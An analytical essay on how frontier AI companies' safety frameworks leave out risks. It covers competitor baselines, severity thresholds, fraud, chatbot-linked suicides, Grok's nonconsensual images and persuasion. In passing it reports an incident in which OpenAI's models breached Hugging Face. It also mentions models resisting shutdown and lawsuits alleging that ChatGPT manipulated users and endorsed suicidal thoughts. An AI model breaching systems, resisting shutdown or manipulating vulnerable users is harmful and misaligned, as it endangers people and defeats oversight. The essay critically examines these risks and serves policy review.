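Suppose, for example, that criminals carry out 1,000 serious cyberattacks a year without AI. One company releases a model that leads to 50 more a year, and decides that a 5% increase is acceptable. A rival then releases a model that also leads to 50 more, but compares it with a world in which the first model already exists, so the increase again looks small. After ten such releases there are 1,500 attacks a year, and every company can truthfully say that its own model made little difference. No company has denied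 that cyberattacks are a problem or that AI makes them worse, but none of their assessments counts all 500 extra attacks.

A reviewer can test an exclusion of this kind by setting the baseline at a date before capable models existed and checking whether the conclusion changes. OpenAI partly does this in its threshold for helping novices with biological weapons, where it compares the model with the tools available in 2021. It therefore can't excuse its model on the grounds that other models already give the same help.

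The industry objects that fixed thresholds can put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. That may be true, but a competitive disadvantage doesn't reduce the total risk.

### What a rival's release allows

Despite its fixed baseline for biology, OpenAI also has a clause that compares it with its rivals. Under the heading "Marginal risk", OpenAI considers what it would do if another developer released a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires in that area, but only on three conditions:

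- OpenAI must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

The reasoning is that an attacker who can use the rival's unprotected model does not need OpenAI's, so OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm than before.

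The duty to acknowledge the change is valuable because outsiders will at least know that OpenAI has used the clause. The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, because the rival's release has already raised the risk and anything OpenAI does afterwards may seem minor in comparison. A promise to remain more protective than the rival requires little of OpenAI if the rival has almost no safeguards.

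In ordinary release decisions, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The framework doesn't make clear whether the three conditions apply to these decisions too.

Other developers have had similar clauses. According to Stelling and colleagues, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, unlike version 2.0, allows the company to justify a release by how little risk it adds relative to competitors. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy said the company might lower its required safeguards if its own contribution to the risk was small because a competitor lacked equivalent safeguards. Anthropic was then to acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest significantly in arguing for regulation to the US government.

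According to the Future of Life Institute's table, Meta would stop developing a model if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario. Taken literally, two equally dangerous models from different companies might both fall below this threshold, because neither would be unique. But Meta also had a lower threshold, and said it would not release a model that gave significant help, even if it was not the only model to do so.

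A good test of any such clause is to imagine that every company adopts it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies take into account the risk they expect from competitors, each may act recklessly partly because it expects the others to. OpenAI's clause avoids the worst of this by requiring that a rival's release be confirmed, not just predicted. If every developer had the same clause, none could use it until one company made a careless release, but that single release would be enough for all the others to start loosening their safeguards.

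### One company cannot lower a risk that depends on all of them

Anthropic made this argument most fully in February 2026, when it introduced version 3.0 of its policy. When it wrote the first version in 2023, it hoped that strict rules for its own models would encourage other companies to adopt similar ones, and that the evidence it gathered at each threshold would help persuade governments and competitors to act. It also hoped that governments would be helping to put the most demanding safeguards in place by the time they became necessary.

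Some of this happened. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the European Union began to require developers to have one. But Anthropic's tests gave ambiguous results, which made it hard to convince anyone else to act, and the political mood had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. Anthropic also concluded that some safeguards it had planned for its most capable models, such as protecting model weights from the world's most capable hackers, might be impossible without collective action. The research organisation RAND calls security against such hackers "currently not possible" and thinks it will probably require help from the national security community.

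Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined their purpose. Instead, it separated the measures it plans to take whatever other companies do from a more ambitious set that it believes would adequately manage the risks if the whole industry adopted them. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public, nonbinding goals, and Anthropic says it will openly grade its own progress towards them. Its Risk Reports, due every three to six months, must address any gaps between its current safeguards and its recommendations for the industry.

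Because of this division, Anthropic can name a risk and describe a demanding safeguard against it without promising to adopt that safeguard. Readers who check only which risks the policy covers would miss this exclusion, so they also need to check which of the two sets each safeguard belongs to.

A reviewer should also ask what the company means when it says it can't act alone. It may mean that no single company can build the safeguard, a claim that outside experts can confirm or dispute, as RAND did for security. Or it may mean that acting alone would do no good, which depends on where the harm comes from. If thieves steal Anthropic's weights, the harm comes from Anthropic's own model, so better security at Anthropic reduces that risk whatever its competitors do. But strict filters at one company do less to stop a terrorist who can use a rival's model.

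Or the company may mean that acting alone would cost too much. Anthropic suggests this when it says that it could afford its current safeguards but may not be able to afford those at higher levels. OpenAI's response after its models attacked and breached Hugging Face, another AI company, offers some evidence on cost. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. One company can evidently take expensive precautions by itself, but two weeks is a short time, and the episode doesn't show that a developer could hold back for a year while its competitors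 continued.

How much a company loses by acting alone also depends on how well it has prepared. In its original policy, Anthropic promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause in training. It later removed this promise, which concerned Collman and colleagues. A company that has not prepared will find a pause more expensive and will have a stronger argument for not pausing.

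Anthropic answers its critics that it is being open about what it can't do, and that publishing the gaps may lead to better policy. Stelling and colleagues credit the company with explaining at length why version 3 dropped its commitment to pause on its own. How useful this openness is will depend on whether Anthropic uses its Risk Reports to name the safeguards it lacks and state how much risk remains without them. Outside reviewers could check its reasoning, but Anthropic requires external review only in certain circumstances. In February it said that its models did not yet require such a review, although it was running pilots.

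### Other policies deal with the rest

OpenAI says in its footnote on severe harm that its "safety stack" addresses many risks below the threshold. It handles persuasion through its rules on model behaviour and use. Google DeepMind says its framework complements Google's existing safety practices.

This division of labour is often sensible. Companies deal with harassment and fraud every day by banning accounts and updating filters, and a framework designed to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release would be poorly suited to that work. The specialists who test for biological weapons are also unlikely to be the best people to judge complaints about harassment.

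If a company excludes a risk because another policy covers it, the reason holds only if that policy can do what the framework would have done. A framework can require a company to test a model before launch and delay the release if the results are bad. A usage policy normally tells customers what they may not do, which is useful but applies after the model is available. A reviewer should therefore ask which policy the company means and check whether it could delay a release. It also helps to know whether the company publishes any results under that policy. If the company refers only to its wider safety work, the reviewer has no specific policy to check.

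Even a named document may not describe what a company does now. Anthropic published an account of open-ended red-teaming in 2022, but Stelling and colleagues didn't find the practice in version 2.2 of its policy and couldn't tell whether it had continued. This is one reason they assessed only frameworks, which are formal commitments. They admit that their method may underrate companies that do good work but describe little of it in their frameworks. A promise in a framework doesn't prove that the company keeps it, either. xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, but it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual public summary of a model and its tests. Outsiders could at least point to the promise xAI had broken.

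### How independent reviewers grade exclusions

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk, scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

Two of the criteria concern what a framework covers. The first is whether it includes the main risks in the research literature. For chatbots, the study lists these as cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, manipulation, automated AI research and loss of control. A company scores higher if it breaks loss of control into more specific dangers or cites the research behind its choice of risks.

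The second criterion is whether the company has justified its exclusions. For each omitted risk, SaferAI wants the company to cite scientific literature, be open about its internal threat modelling, or name outside experts and give their reasons. It gives extra credit to a company that says which risks it might monitor in future and under what conditions.

| Company | Main risks covered | Exclusions justified |
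|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 75% | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 10% |
| Anthropic | 50% | 25% |
| xAI | 50% | 0% |
| Magic | 50% | 0% |
| G42 | 25% | 25% |
| Meta | 25% | 10% |
| NVIDIA | 25% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 0% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% |
| Naver | 25% | 0% |
| Cohere | 10% | 10% |

The median score is 25% for coverage and 10% for justification, so companies are worse at explaining their omissions than at covering the main risks. They have little reason to improve if they care only about their overall score. Each criterion makes up half of a group worth 40% of the marks for risk identification, which is a quarter of the total, so a company that justified none of its exclusions would lose five points out of a hundred.

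OpenAI scored highest for justification, at 50%, which on SaferAI's scale means that important gaps remain. The study praises OpenAI and Meta for publishing the criteria a risk must meet, but says that neither explains why the excluded risks fail those criteria. Cohere names the risks it rejects and gives a reason, yet it scored only 10%, which suggests that SaferAI wanted evidence as well as an explanation. A developer could do better than any of the twelve by publishing its criteria, naming each excluded risk and the criterion it fails, and citing the evidence.

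Google DeepMind's 10% is harder to understand. A company can also satisfy the criterion on exclusions by covering every main risk and breaking down loss of control. The study says elsewhere that Google DeepMind covers all four suggested risk domains and breaks down loss of control. SaferAI publishes its reasons for all 780 individual scores, so readers can check any that seem surprising.

The study also looked for a commitment, like the one OpenAI dropped in version 2, to search for risks that nobody has identified yet. No company scored above 10%.

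SaferAI was not a fully independent judge. It took its criteria from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), which had already argued that company policies depart from normal risk management without clear justification. Campos, Papadatos and Murray worked on both that paper and SaferAI's study, so SaferAI was partly measuring companies against its own idea of good practice. It had also helped G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, write the framework that came third overall. The study discloses this, and describes its standard as an aspiration that reflects practice in older industries.

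Other reviewers reach different rankings. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, at 21% to 20%. AI Lab Watch, which also scores AI companies on safety, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index for winter 2025 also rated Google DeepMind higher than Meta. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on explicit commitments in frameworks, since the other two also count things like safety research and model cards. The index uses 33 indicators in six areas, so a company's overall result is weak evidence of how well it justifies its exclusions.

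For that purpose, the Future of Life Institute's comparison table is more useful, although it contains no grades. It compares each framework with the European Union's code of practice, which asks companies to justify the level of risk they accept. The institute found that OpenAI hadn't explained how it defined its thresholds, and it quoted Anthropic as "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". Thresholds matter for exclusions because each one leaves out whatever falls just below it. The institute found no public framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud, so readers have no stated reasons to test for those companies.

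Collman and colleagues don't give scores either. They examined frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found that none of the five companies had estimated the total risk it was creating, including from dangers it hadn't identified. The three authors think frontier AI research is very likely to result in disasters on the scale of human extinction, but their finding doesn't depend on that view. The frameworks were all from March 2025 or earlier, and the companies have since replaced every one. SaferAI's scores are also out of date, because they cover version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and not version 3.0 or its successors.

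Even a current score would reflect only what a company has written down. SaferAI gives credit for having a threshold whether or not it is low enough to catch a dangerous model, and it can't tell whether the company keeps its promises. Its list of main risks also leaves out fraud, surveillance and discrimination, so a framework could probably earn full marks for coverage without mentioning any of them.

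## Harms too small or too gradual to count as catastrophic

Most frameworks leave out fraud, chatbot-related suicide and sexual images made without consent, largely because of their severity thresholds. The highest published monetary threshold is at least 200 times the lowest. Some thresholds also exclude any harm that affects people one at a time, no matter how many it affects.

### The severity thresholds in numbers

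OpenAI's threshold of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars used to be less exact. The 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* had the same dollar figure but gave no number of people, referring only to the severe harm or death of "many individuals". Somebody could have argued that fifty deaths met that standard, but fifty is clearly below the current casualty threshold.

Anthropic gives no figure for "catastrophic risk". It uses the term in its plain meaning, for the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". The closest it comes to a figure is a footnote that limits its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to those that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. COVID-19 killed millions of people, so on this one threshold Anthropic's bar is far above OpenAI's. For known chemical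 and biological weapons, Anthropic refers only to "serious potential for catastrophic damages", which leaves it unclear whether an attack that killed 500 people would qualify.

Google DeepMind (2025) described its threshold for harmful manipulation in terms of "expected harm at severe scale", without a number for "severe". Expected harm normally means probability multiplied by damage, so a small risk to each of a very large number of people can add up to a lot of expected harm. Meta's framework of February 2025 had no general figure for severity either. But it listed widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams among the outcomes Meta wanted to prevent, which shows that a developer can include fraud in a framework.

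The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers have no standard numerical definition of catastrophic harm, and suggests that frameworks prioritise economic damage on the scale of tens of billions of dollars. For comparison, it cites the UK's National Risk Register, in which the government classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds of damage.

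The legal figures are much lower. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written partly to comply with California's SB 53, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, "arising from a single incident". This is a paraphrase of the statute, which counts serious injuries along with deaths.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 set a somewhat higher threshold of at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law, so these figures may no longer apply. The amended text is the place to check whether the harm must come from one incident.

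| Text | People | Money | Must it be one incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion | Yes |
| UK National Risk Register, as the Frontier Model Forum describes it | More than 1,000 deaths | Tens of billions of pounds | Yes, an event |
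| Frontier Model Forum, on frameworks in general | "Many people" | Tens of billions of dollars | Not stated |
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta | No general figure | No general figure | Not stated |

On the lowest possible reading, OpenAI's own definition starts at 2,000 people and $200 billion, which is 40 times the deaths and 200 times the money in its legal framework. An AI-assisted attack that killed 500 people would therefore be well over the legal framework's threshold but well under the one in OpenAI's own definition.

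### How the same toll can count or not count

Suppose a billion people use a chatbot, and each year it leads to the death of one user in every ten million. That is 100 deaths a year, in 100 separate incidents. Each incident falls far below a threshold of 50 deaths in a single incident, and the yearly total falls far below a threshold of thousands. Now suppose a different model creates a 1% chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people. Its expected toll is also 100 deaths a year, but the attack would meet every numerical threshold in the table.

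If *N* people use a model and each has a yearly chance *p* of dying because of it, the expected number of deaths per year is *N* × *p*. A single-incident threshold depends only on how many people die at once, which for the chatbot is always one. Doubling the number of users would therefore double the expected deaths without bringing the harm any closer to the threshold.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not require the harm to come from a single incident, so 100 deaths a year could in principle be counted together as 2,000 after twenty years. However, a harm that slow would probably fail OpenAI's other criteria.

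The same thing happens with money. Two million frauds of $500 each add up to California's figure of $1 billion, but the largest single loss is $500. Whether the frauds meet the threshold depends largely on what counts as an "incident". A lawyer could plausibly call them a single incident if one gang ran them all from one system over a weekend, but hardly anyone would if 5,000 gangs ran 400 each over a year. Neither case would reach OpenAI's threshold, since $200 billion would take 400 million frauds of this size.

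A severity threshold sorts harms by how concentrated they are, so two harms with the same expected toll can fall on opposite sides of it. Equal expected tolls don't necessarily justify equal treatment, though. Over ten years, the chatbot in the example would almost certainly kill about 1,000 people. Over the same period, there is about a 90% chance that no attack happens and about a 10% chance that one kills at least 10,000 people. Many people would pay more to avoid the risk of an attack, and they'd have good reasons. An attack on that scale could overwhelm hospitals and cause further deaths. The 1% annual chance of an attack is also a guess, and the true figure might be 5%.

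If the chatbot's rate were instead one death per million users, it would kill 1,000 people a year, ten times the expected toll of the attack. Ranking the attack first would then mean giving each death in it at least ten times the weight of a death caused by the chatbot. Perhaps that much extra weight can be defended, but developers don't have to defend it under a fixed severity threshold, which excludes the smaller incidents before anyone compares the totals.

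A more practical argument for treating the two differently is that a harm this rare is almost impossible to detect before release. At one death per ten million users, a developer would have to watch about 30 million people for a year to have a 95% chance of seeing even one. The developer can test for the behaviour behind the harm, such as whether the model encourages someone who describes a plan to kill themselves, but that behaviour only loosely predicts the number of deaths.

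These rates are invented, and they leave out anyone a chatbot might save by persuading them to get help. A proper estimate would subtract those people.

### Suicide and dependence on chatbots

The best-known figures on chatbots and mental health come from OpenAI. According to the Cyberbullying Research Center, the company's statistics from October 2025 showed about 560,000 users a week with signs consistent with psychosis or mania, and more than 1.2 million who discussed suicide. OpenAI also reported that a similar number seemed heavily emotionally attached to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had at least 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first group was about 0.07% of users and the other two were about 0.15% each.

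These numbers describe who uses ChatGPT but don't measure its effect on them. Among 800 million people, many will be suicidal in any given week for reasons unrelated to a chatbot, and some of them will mention it to ChatGPT. To find an effect, researchers would have to compare users with similar people who don't use a chatbot. OpenAI also chose the definitions and did the counting itself.

Still, if the chatbot's replies caused just one in 10,000 of those 1.2 million people to die by suicide, that would be 120 deaths. Nobody knows whether the real proportion is higher, lower or zero. A developer that took the question seriously would want to find out, but a severity threshold gives it no reason to, because the answer is unlikely to change whether the harm meets the threshold.

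Court cases are the other main source of evidence, and so far they consist mostly of allegations. In 2025 Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They produced chat logs and alleged that ChatGPT had validated his most self-destructive thoughts. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, OpenAI denied responsibility and said that, so far as the death had a "cause", Adam's misuse and unauthorised use of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to it. The logs are evidence of what the chatbot wrote, but it is much harder to determine whether Adam would have lived without it.

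More families sued, and in February 2026 the California Superior Court in San Francisco coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information on how to harm themselves. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 cases, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

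One of the newer cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His family alleges that ChatGPT brought up dark philosophical ideas unprompted, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when he asked whether he should kill himself. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. If correct, that rules out some other explanations, but it doesn't establish that ChatGPT was the cause. In two other new cases, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works allege that months of psychological manipulation by ChatGPT gave them "AI-induced psychosis", a phrase that comes from the litigation and is not an established diagnosis.

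In early December, OpenAI was still arguing that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, which would protect it from the stricter standards of product liability law. The families argue that ChatGPT is a product and that OpenAI's decision to put emotional intimacy ahead of safety was a design defect. If OpenAI wins this point, the families will lose some of their claims, but the court will not have decided whether the chatbot is safe.

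State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida sued in June, and eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. Their examples include encouragement of suicide and violence, dangerous medical advice, and bad tax advice. Oregon sued in November, seeking $2.035 billion, a figure that is not a measurement of damage. Attorney General Dan Rayfield alleged in *AG takes action against Open AI* (Oregon Attorney General, 2026) that OpenAI knows ChatGPT is harming children and has failed to fix it.

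These are largely consumer-protection cases, so a state could win by proving that OpenAI misled parents, without any court deciding that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Even if several states won, the number of deaths per ten million users in the earlier example might remain as uncertain as it is now.

An allegation dropped in a criminal case can also reappear in a civil suit. *From murders to suicides* reports that James Gates is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Prosecutors in North Carolina had charged her with attempted murder but dropped the case in April 2026 for lack of evidence. The same article describes a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people. Even if the plaintiffs in that lawsuit prove all their claims, two deaths are far fewer than the 50 in OpenAI's legal framework.

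Tests of the product give firmer evidence about a narrower question. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a teen version in August 2026. They explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, and the parent accounts received no alerts. Some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, and it rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk". Even a reader who disagrees with that rating can accept that the missing alerts were a safeguard failure, whether or not they have led to harm.

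Dependence is even harder to fit into a framework than suicide, because it may never cause a death or a financial loss, and it builds up over months without a distinct incident. According to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*, OpenAI reported in October that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average. This is mildly reassuring about teenagers in general, but it is very weak evidence about dependence, because the average could be that low even if a small minority spent half the night on ChatGPT.

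### Fraud

Criminals use AI for fraud, and the World Internet Conference counted fraud among the crimes that already do substantial harm. But AI's share of that harm is hard to work out. A victim who loses money to a fake relative on the phone usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote the script, and the police may never find out either. Criminals also used the same tricks long before chatbots, so total fraud losses overstate what AI has added.

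The totals are still useful for checking a threshold. Americans reported losing $12.5 billion to fraud of every kind in 2024, according to the US Federal Trade Commission. If a single AI model had caused all of it, which is an absurd assumption, the losses would be more than twelve times California's $1 billion figure, but spread across a vast number of separate incidents. They would take sixteen years to reach OpenAI's $200 billion threshold. Many victims never report a fraud, so the real losses are higher, perhaps much higher. But OpenAI can't be using a threshold about sixteen times a whole country's annual reported fraud to decide how much fraud is acceptable, and has instead left fraud to be handled elsewhere.

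### Sexual images made without consent

Thresholds measured in deaths and dollars barely count the harm from fake nude images. A woman who finds one of herself circulating at work may lose her job, her friends or her health, but she has not died and may have lost no money. Even if this happened to a million women, the total by those measures would still be close to zero.

In the clearest case so far, around the new year of 2026, users of the social network X had xAI's model Grok make sexualised pictures of people, often from ordinary photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, more than 20,000 of which appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample and couldn't tell how many of the adults had consented, though many women said publicly that they had not. xAI already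 had a safety framework, but neither of its limits, on restricted science questions and on dishonesty, covered pictures.

Unlike a death per ten million users, this failure would have been easy to find before release. A tester with one photograph could have found it in ten minutes, so rarity, measurement problems and the expense of testing can't explain the omission.

Developers deal with part of the problem elsewhere. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes how the company filters child sexual abuse material out of its training data and reports attempts to misuse its products for such material. Images of adults are harder to filter because a legal picture and an abusive one can look identical, and the difference is whether the person agreed. A rule about editing strangers' photographs is still possible.

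### Whether one document has to cover them

Developers answer that no single document can govern every harm, and that frameworks were never meant to. Anthropic wants its policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. OpenAI describes safety work that runs from choosing training data, through further training and evaluations before release, to monitoring afterwards. The Frontier Model Forum adds that governments broadly agree about the dangers that frameworks cover, while cultural factors may shape how people see other AI risks. A company would therefore struggle to write a single worldwide rule about sexual content, though it can write one about nerve agents.

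Recent events give this defence some support. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would restrict practical information about weapons for teenagers, end chats in which a user seems fixated on violence, and tell parents when it pauses a teenager's account for repeatedly discussing violence. It did this without changing the Preparedness Framework. It will also publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and update it every six months, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. OpenAI revises the framework every year or two, so it would be poorly suited to changes like these.

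The Raines sued in 2025, and OpenAI was still announcing basic protections for teenagers more than a year later, with the product in use the whole time. If experts at OpenAI found that a new model could help a novice make a pathogen, the framework would require the company to wait until it had safeguards, but it would not require the company to wait if they found that the same model was more likely than the last one to agree with a suicidal teenager.

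The main objection to leaving such harms out is that the framework is often the only public text that commits a developer to holding a model back. There are exceptions. After OpenAI withdrew a 2025 update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, it wrote, outside its framework, that it would treat problems of model behaviour as reasons to block a launch. That promise is much vaguer than a capability threshold. OpenAI didn't say how much flattery would block a launch, so an outsider would find it hard to tell whether the company had kept its word.

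The objection is weaker against Anthropic, which no longer promises to pause on its own even for the risks its policy does cover. Adding self-harm to that policy wouldn't create a power to stop a release. It might still help, because Anthropic uses its Risk Reports to explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks, and those reports could easily include an estimate of deaths or losses per million users.

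Courts could in theory address the harms that the frameworks leave out, though a lawsuit usually begins after somebody has been hurt. In September 2026 Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. The eight states are also asking for an order, but theirs would stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values, which has little to do with teenagers in distress.

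Even without a full capability threshold, a developer could estimate the yearly toll of each excluded harm, publish the estimate with its uncertainties, and name in advance the figure at which it would delay a release or withdraw a feature. The estimate for suicide would be rough, and the one for intimate images would need a unit other than deaths or dollars, such as the number of people whose pictures users altered without permission. OpenAI's first Community Safety Report will be an early chance to see whether any developer will do this. A report that lists banned accounts and new filters would be welcome, but it wouldn't change the release rule unless it also set a figure that triggers a decision.

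## Persuasion, concentrated power and other effects on society

Suppose a bank closes a call centre and dismisses 400 people. A model from one company now answers the phone, a second company wrote the software around it, and the bank's directors had wanted to cut costs for years. Another bank uses the same model to help its staff answer calls faster, and dismisses nobody. A test before release could have shown that the model was good at answering calls, but not which bank would close a call centre or how much the model contributed to that decision.

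Effects on society often have several causes and build up over years, and there may be nobody clearly at fault. Frameworks suit a harm in which one model supplies a step that an attacker was missing, because the developer can test for that ability and block it. But if a developer withholds a model to protect jobs in a bank's call centres, the bank will probably buy a similar one from a competitor.

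In response to this difficulty, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, whereas Google DeepMind added a very similar risk to its framework five months later.

### Why OpenAI removed persuasion

OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023 and included persuasion among the risks it tracked. It reserved the Critical level for a model that could convince "almost anyone to take action on a belief that goes against their natural interest". The blogger thezvi, who quotes that definition, thought including persuasion was one of the best things about the framework, because other companies had left it out.

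Version 2 has no persuasion category, even among the Research Categories, which include nuclear weapons and autonomous replication. OpenAI gave two reasons: persuasion risks don't fit its criteria for inclusion, though it didn't say which of the five they fail, and many of these risks "require solutions at a systemic or societal level".

In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company named three places where it would deal with persuasion instead:

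- its Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave;
- its restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying;
- its investigations into misuse, including influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion.

OpenAI also said it would continue to study how persuasive its models are. For the societal part, it cited its work on C2PA, an industry standard for recording where digital content came from, and its support for state laws on the same subject.

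None of these measures sets a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI must hold a model back. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI would no longer assess its models before release for the risk that they could manipulate people.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still covers some persuasion. Its Research Categories include long-range autonomy, which OpenAI defines to include successful social engineering, meaning tricking people into giving an attacker access or information. The Research Categories therefore cover a model that tricks an employee into revealing a password, but not one that persuades a million people not to vote.

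### The dispute over the removal

Several experts who spoke to Goldman and Kahn objected. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at Brookings and two other research organisations, said OpenAI had ignored context, because persuasion may be far more dangerous to children or people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that helps people detect AI-manipulated content, called the change a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about a pattern of companies giving a risk lower priority just as their models get closer to posing it.

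An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, speaking anonymously, defended the decision. He thought it reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through terms of service, because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and its effects are more mixed than those of help with a weapon or a cyberattack. He has a point about the mixed effects. Researchers at Cornell and MIT had found that conversations with a chatbot could lead people to question conspiracy theories, and a developer could hardly remove a model's ability to mislead people without also removing its ability to correct them.

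thezvi made the most detailed objection. The only technical ground for the removal that he could find was OpenAI's requirement that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He accepts that this requirement has a purpose, since society can often deal with a reversible harm after it starts. But very strong persuasion might prevent its own correction, because the people it had persuaded would no longer want to undo it. He concludes that OpenAI was thinking of persuasion as it was in 2025 and neglecting what it might become.

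No published test has found a model with that kind of power, so his argument does little to justify a strict threshold for persuasion now. It is still a good reason to put persuasion on the research list, and OpenAI has not adequately explained why it left persuasion off that list too.

OpenAI does include harmful manipulation in its later Frontier Governance Framework, describing it as the "strategic distortion of human behavior". But it estimates the severity and probability of harm only for the other three categories. It says it is still developing an approach to manipulation, and that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That is plausible for influence operations, which investigators often recognise by a pattern across many accounts. However, OpenAI can't use monitoring to find out before a launch that its new model is twice as persuasive as the old one, and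 people have already read the messages by the time a pattern appears.

### What Google DeepMind added

On 22 September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in version 3.0 of its framework. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the company was concerned with models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts".

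Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April, keeps the threshold. The threshold's full wording also requires that the change in beliefs and behaviour happen over the course of interactions with the model and reasonably result in additional expected harm "at severe scale". A footnote explains that "additional" means compared with a world without generative AI, so Google DeepMind can't discount its model's persuasiveness at this stage by pointing to other chatbots.

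A model that reaches the threshold needs safeguards and a safety case, and Google DeepMind can release it widely only after an internal governance body accepts the remaining risk. OpenAI requires less for manipulation in both of its frameworks. However, Google DeepMind calls the threshold "exploratory" and warns that it may change substantially. It also doesn't name the high-stakes contexts, so a reader can't tell whether they include elections.

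Google DeepMind agrees that manipulation does its harm relatively slowly and that society has some defences against it. It gives this as a reason not to recommend very expensive security for the model's weights. If thezvi is right about OpenAI's reason for the removal, both companies observed that the harm is slow, but Google DeepMind chose a lighter rule and OpenAI chose none.

Google DeepMind has also tried to measure manipulation, in a study it described in March 2026 (Google DeepMind, 2026). It recorded participants' attitudes, randomly assigned the participants to a condition without AI or to one of two kinds of steering by a model, "explicit" and "non-explicit", and then measured their attitudes and behaviour again. The company wanted to know both whether manipulation works and how readily a model attempts it, since a model's ability to manipulate can differ from how often it tries.

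### The 2026 persuasion experiments

When OpenAI removed persuasion from its safety framework, nobody had good evidence on whether AI could out-persuade skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues have since provided some in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). Most of them work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, registering their plans before collecting data.

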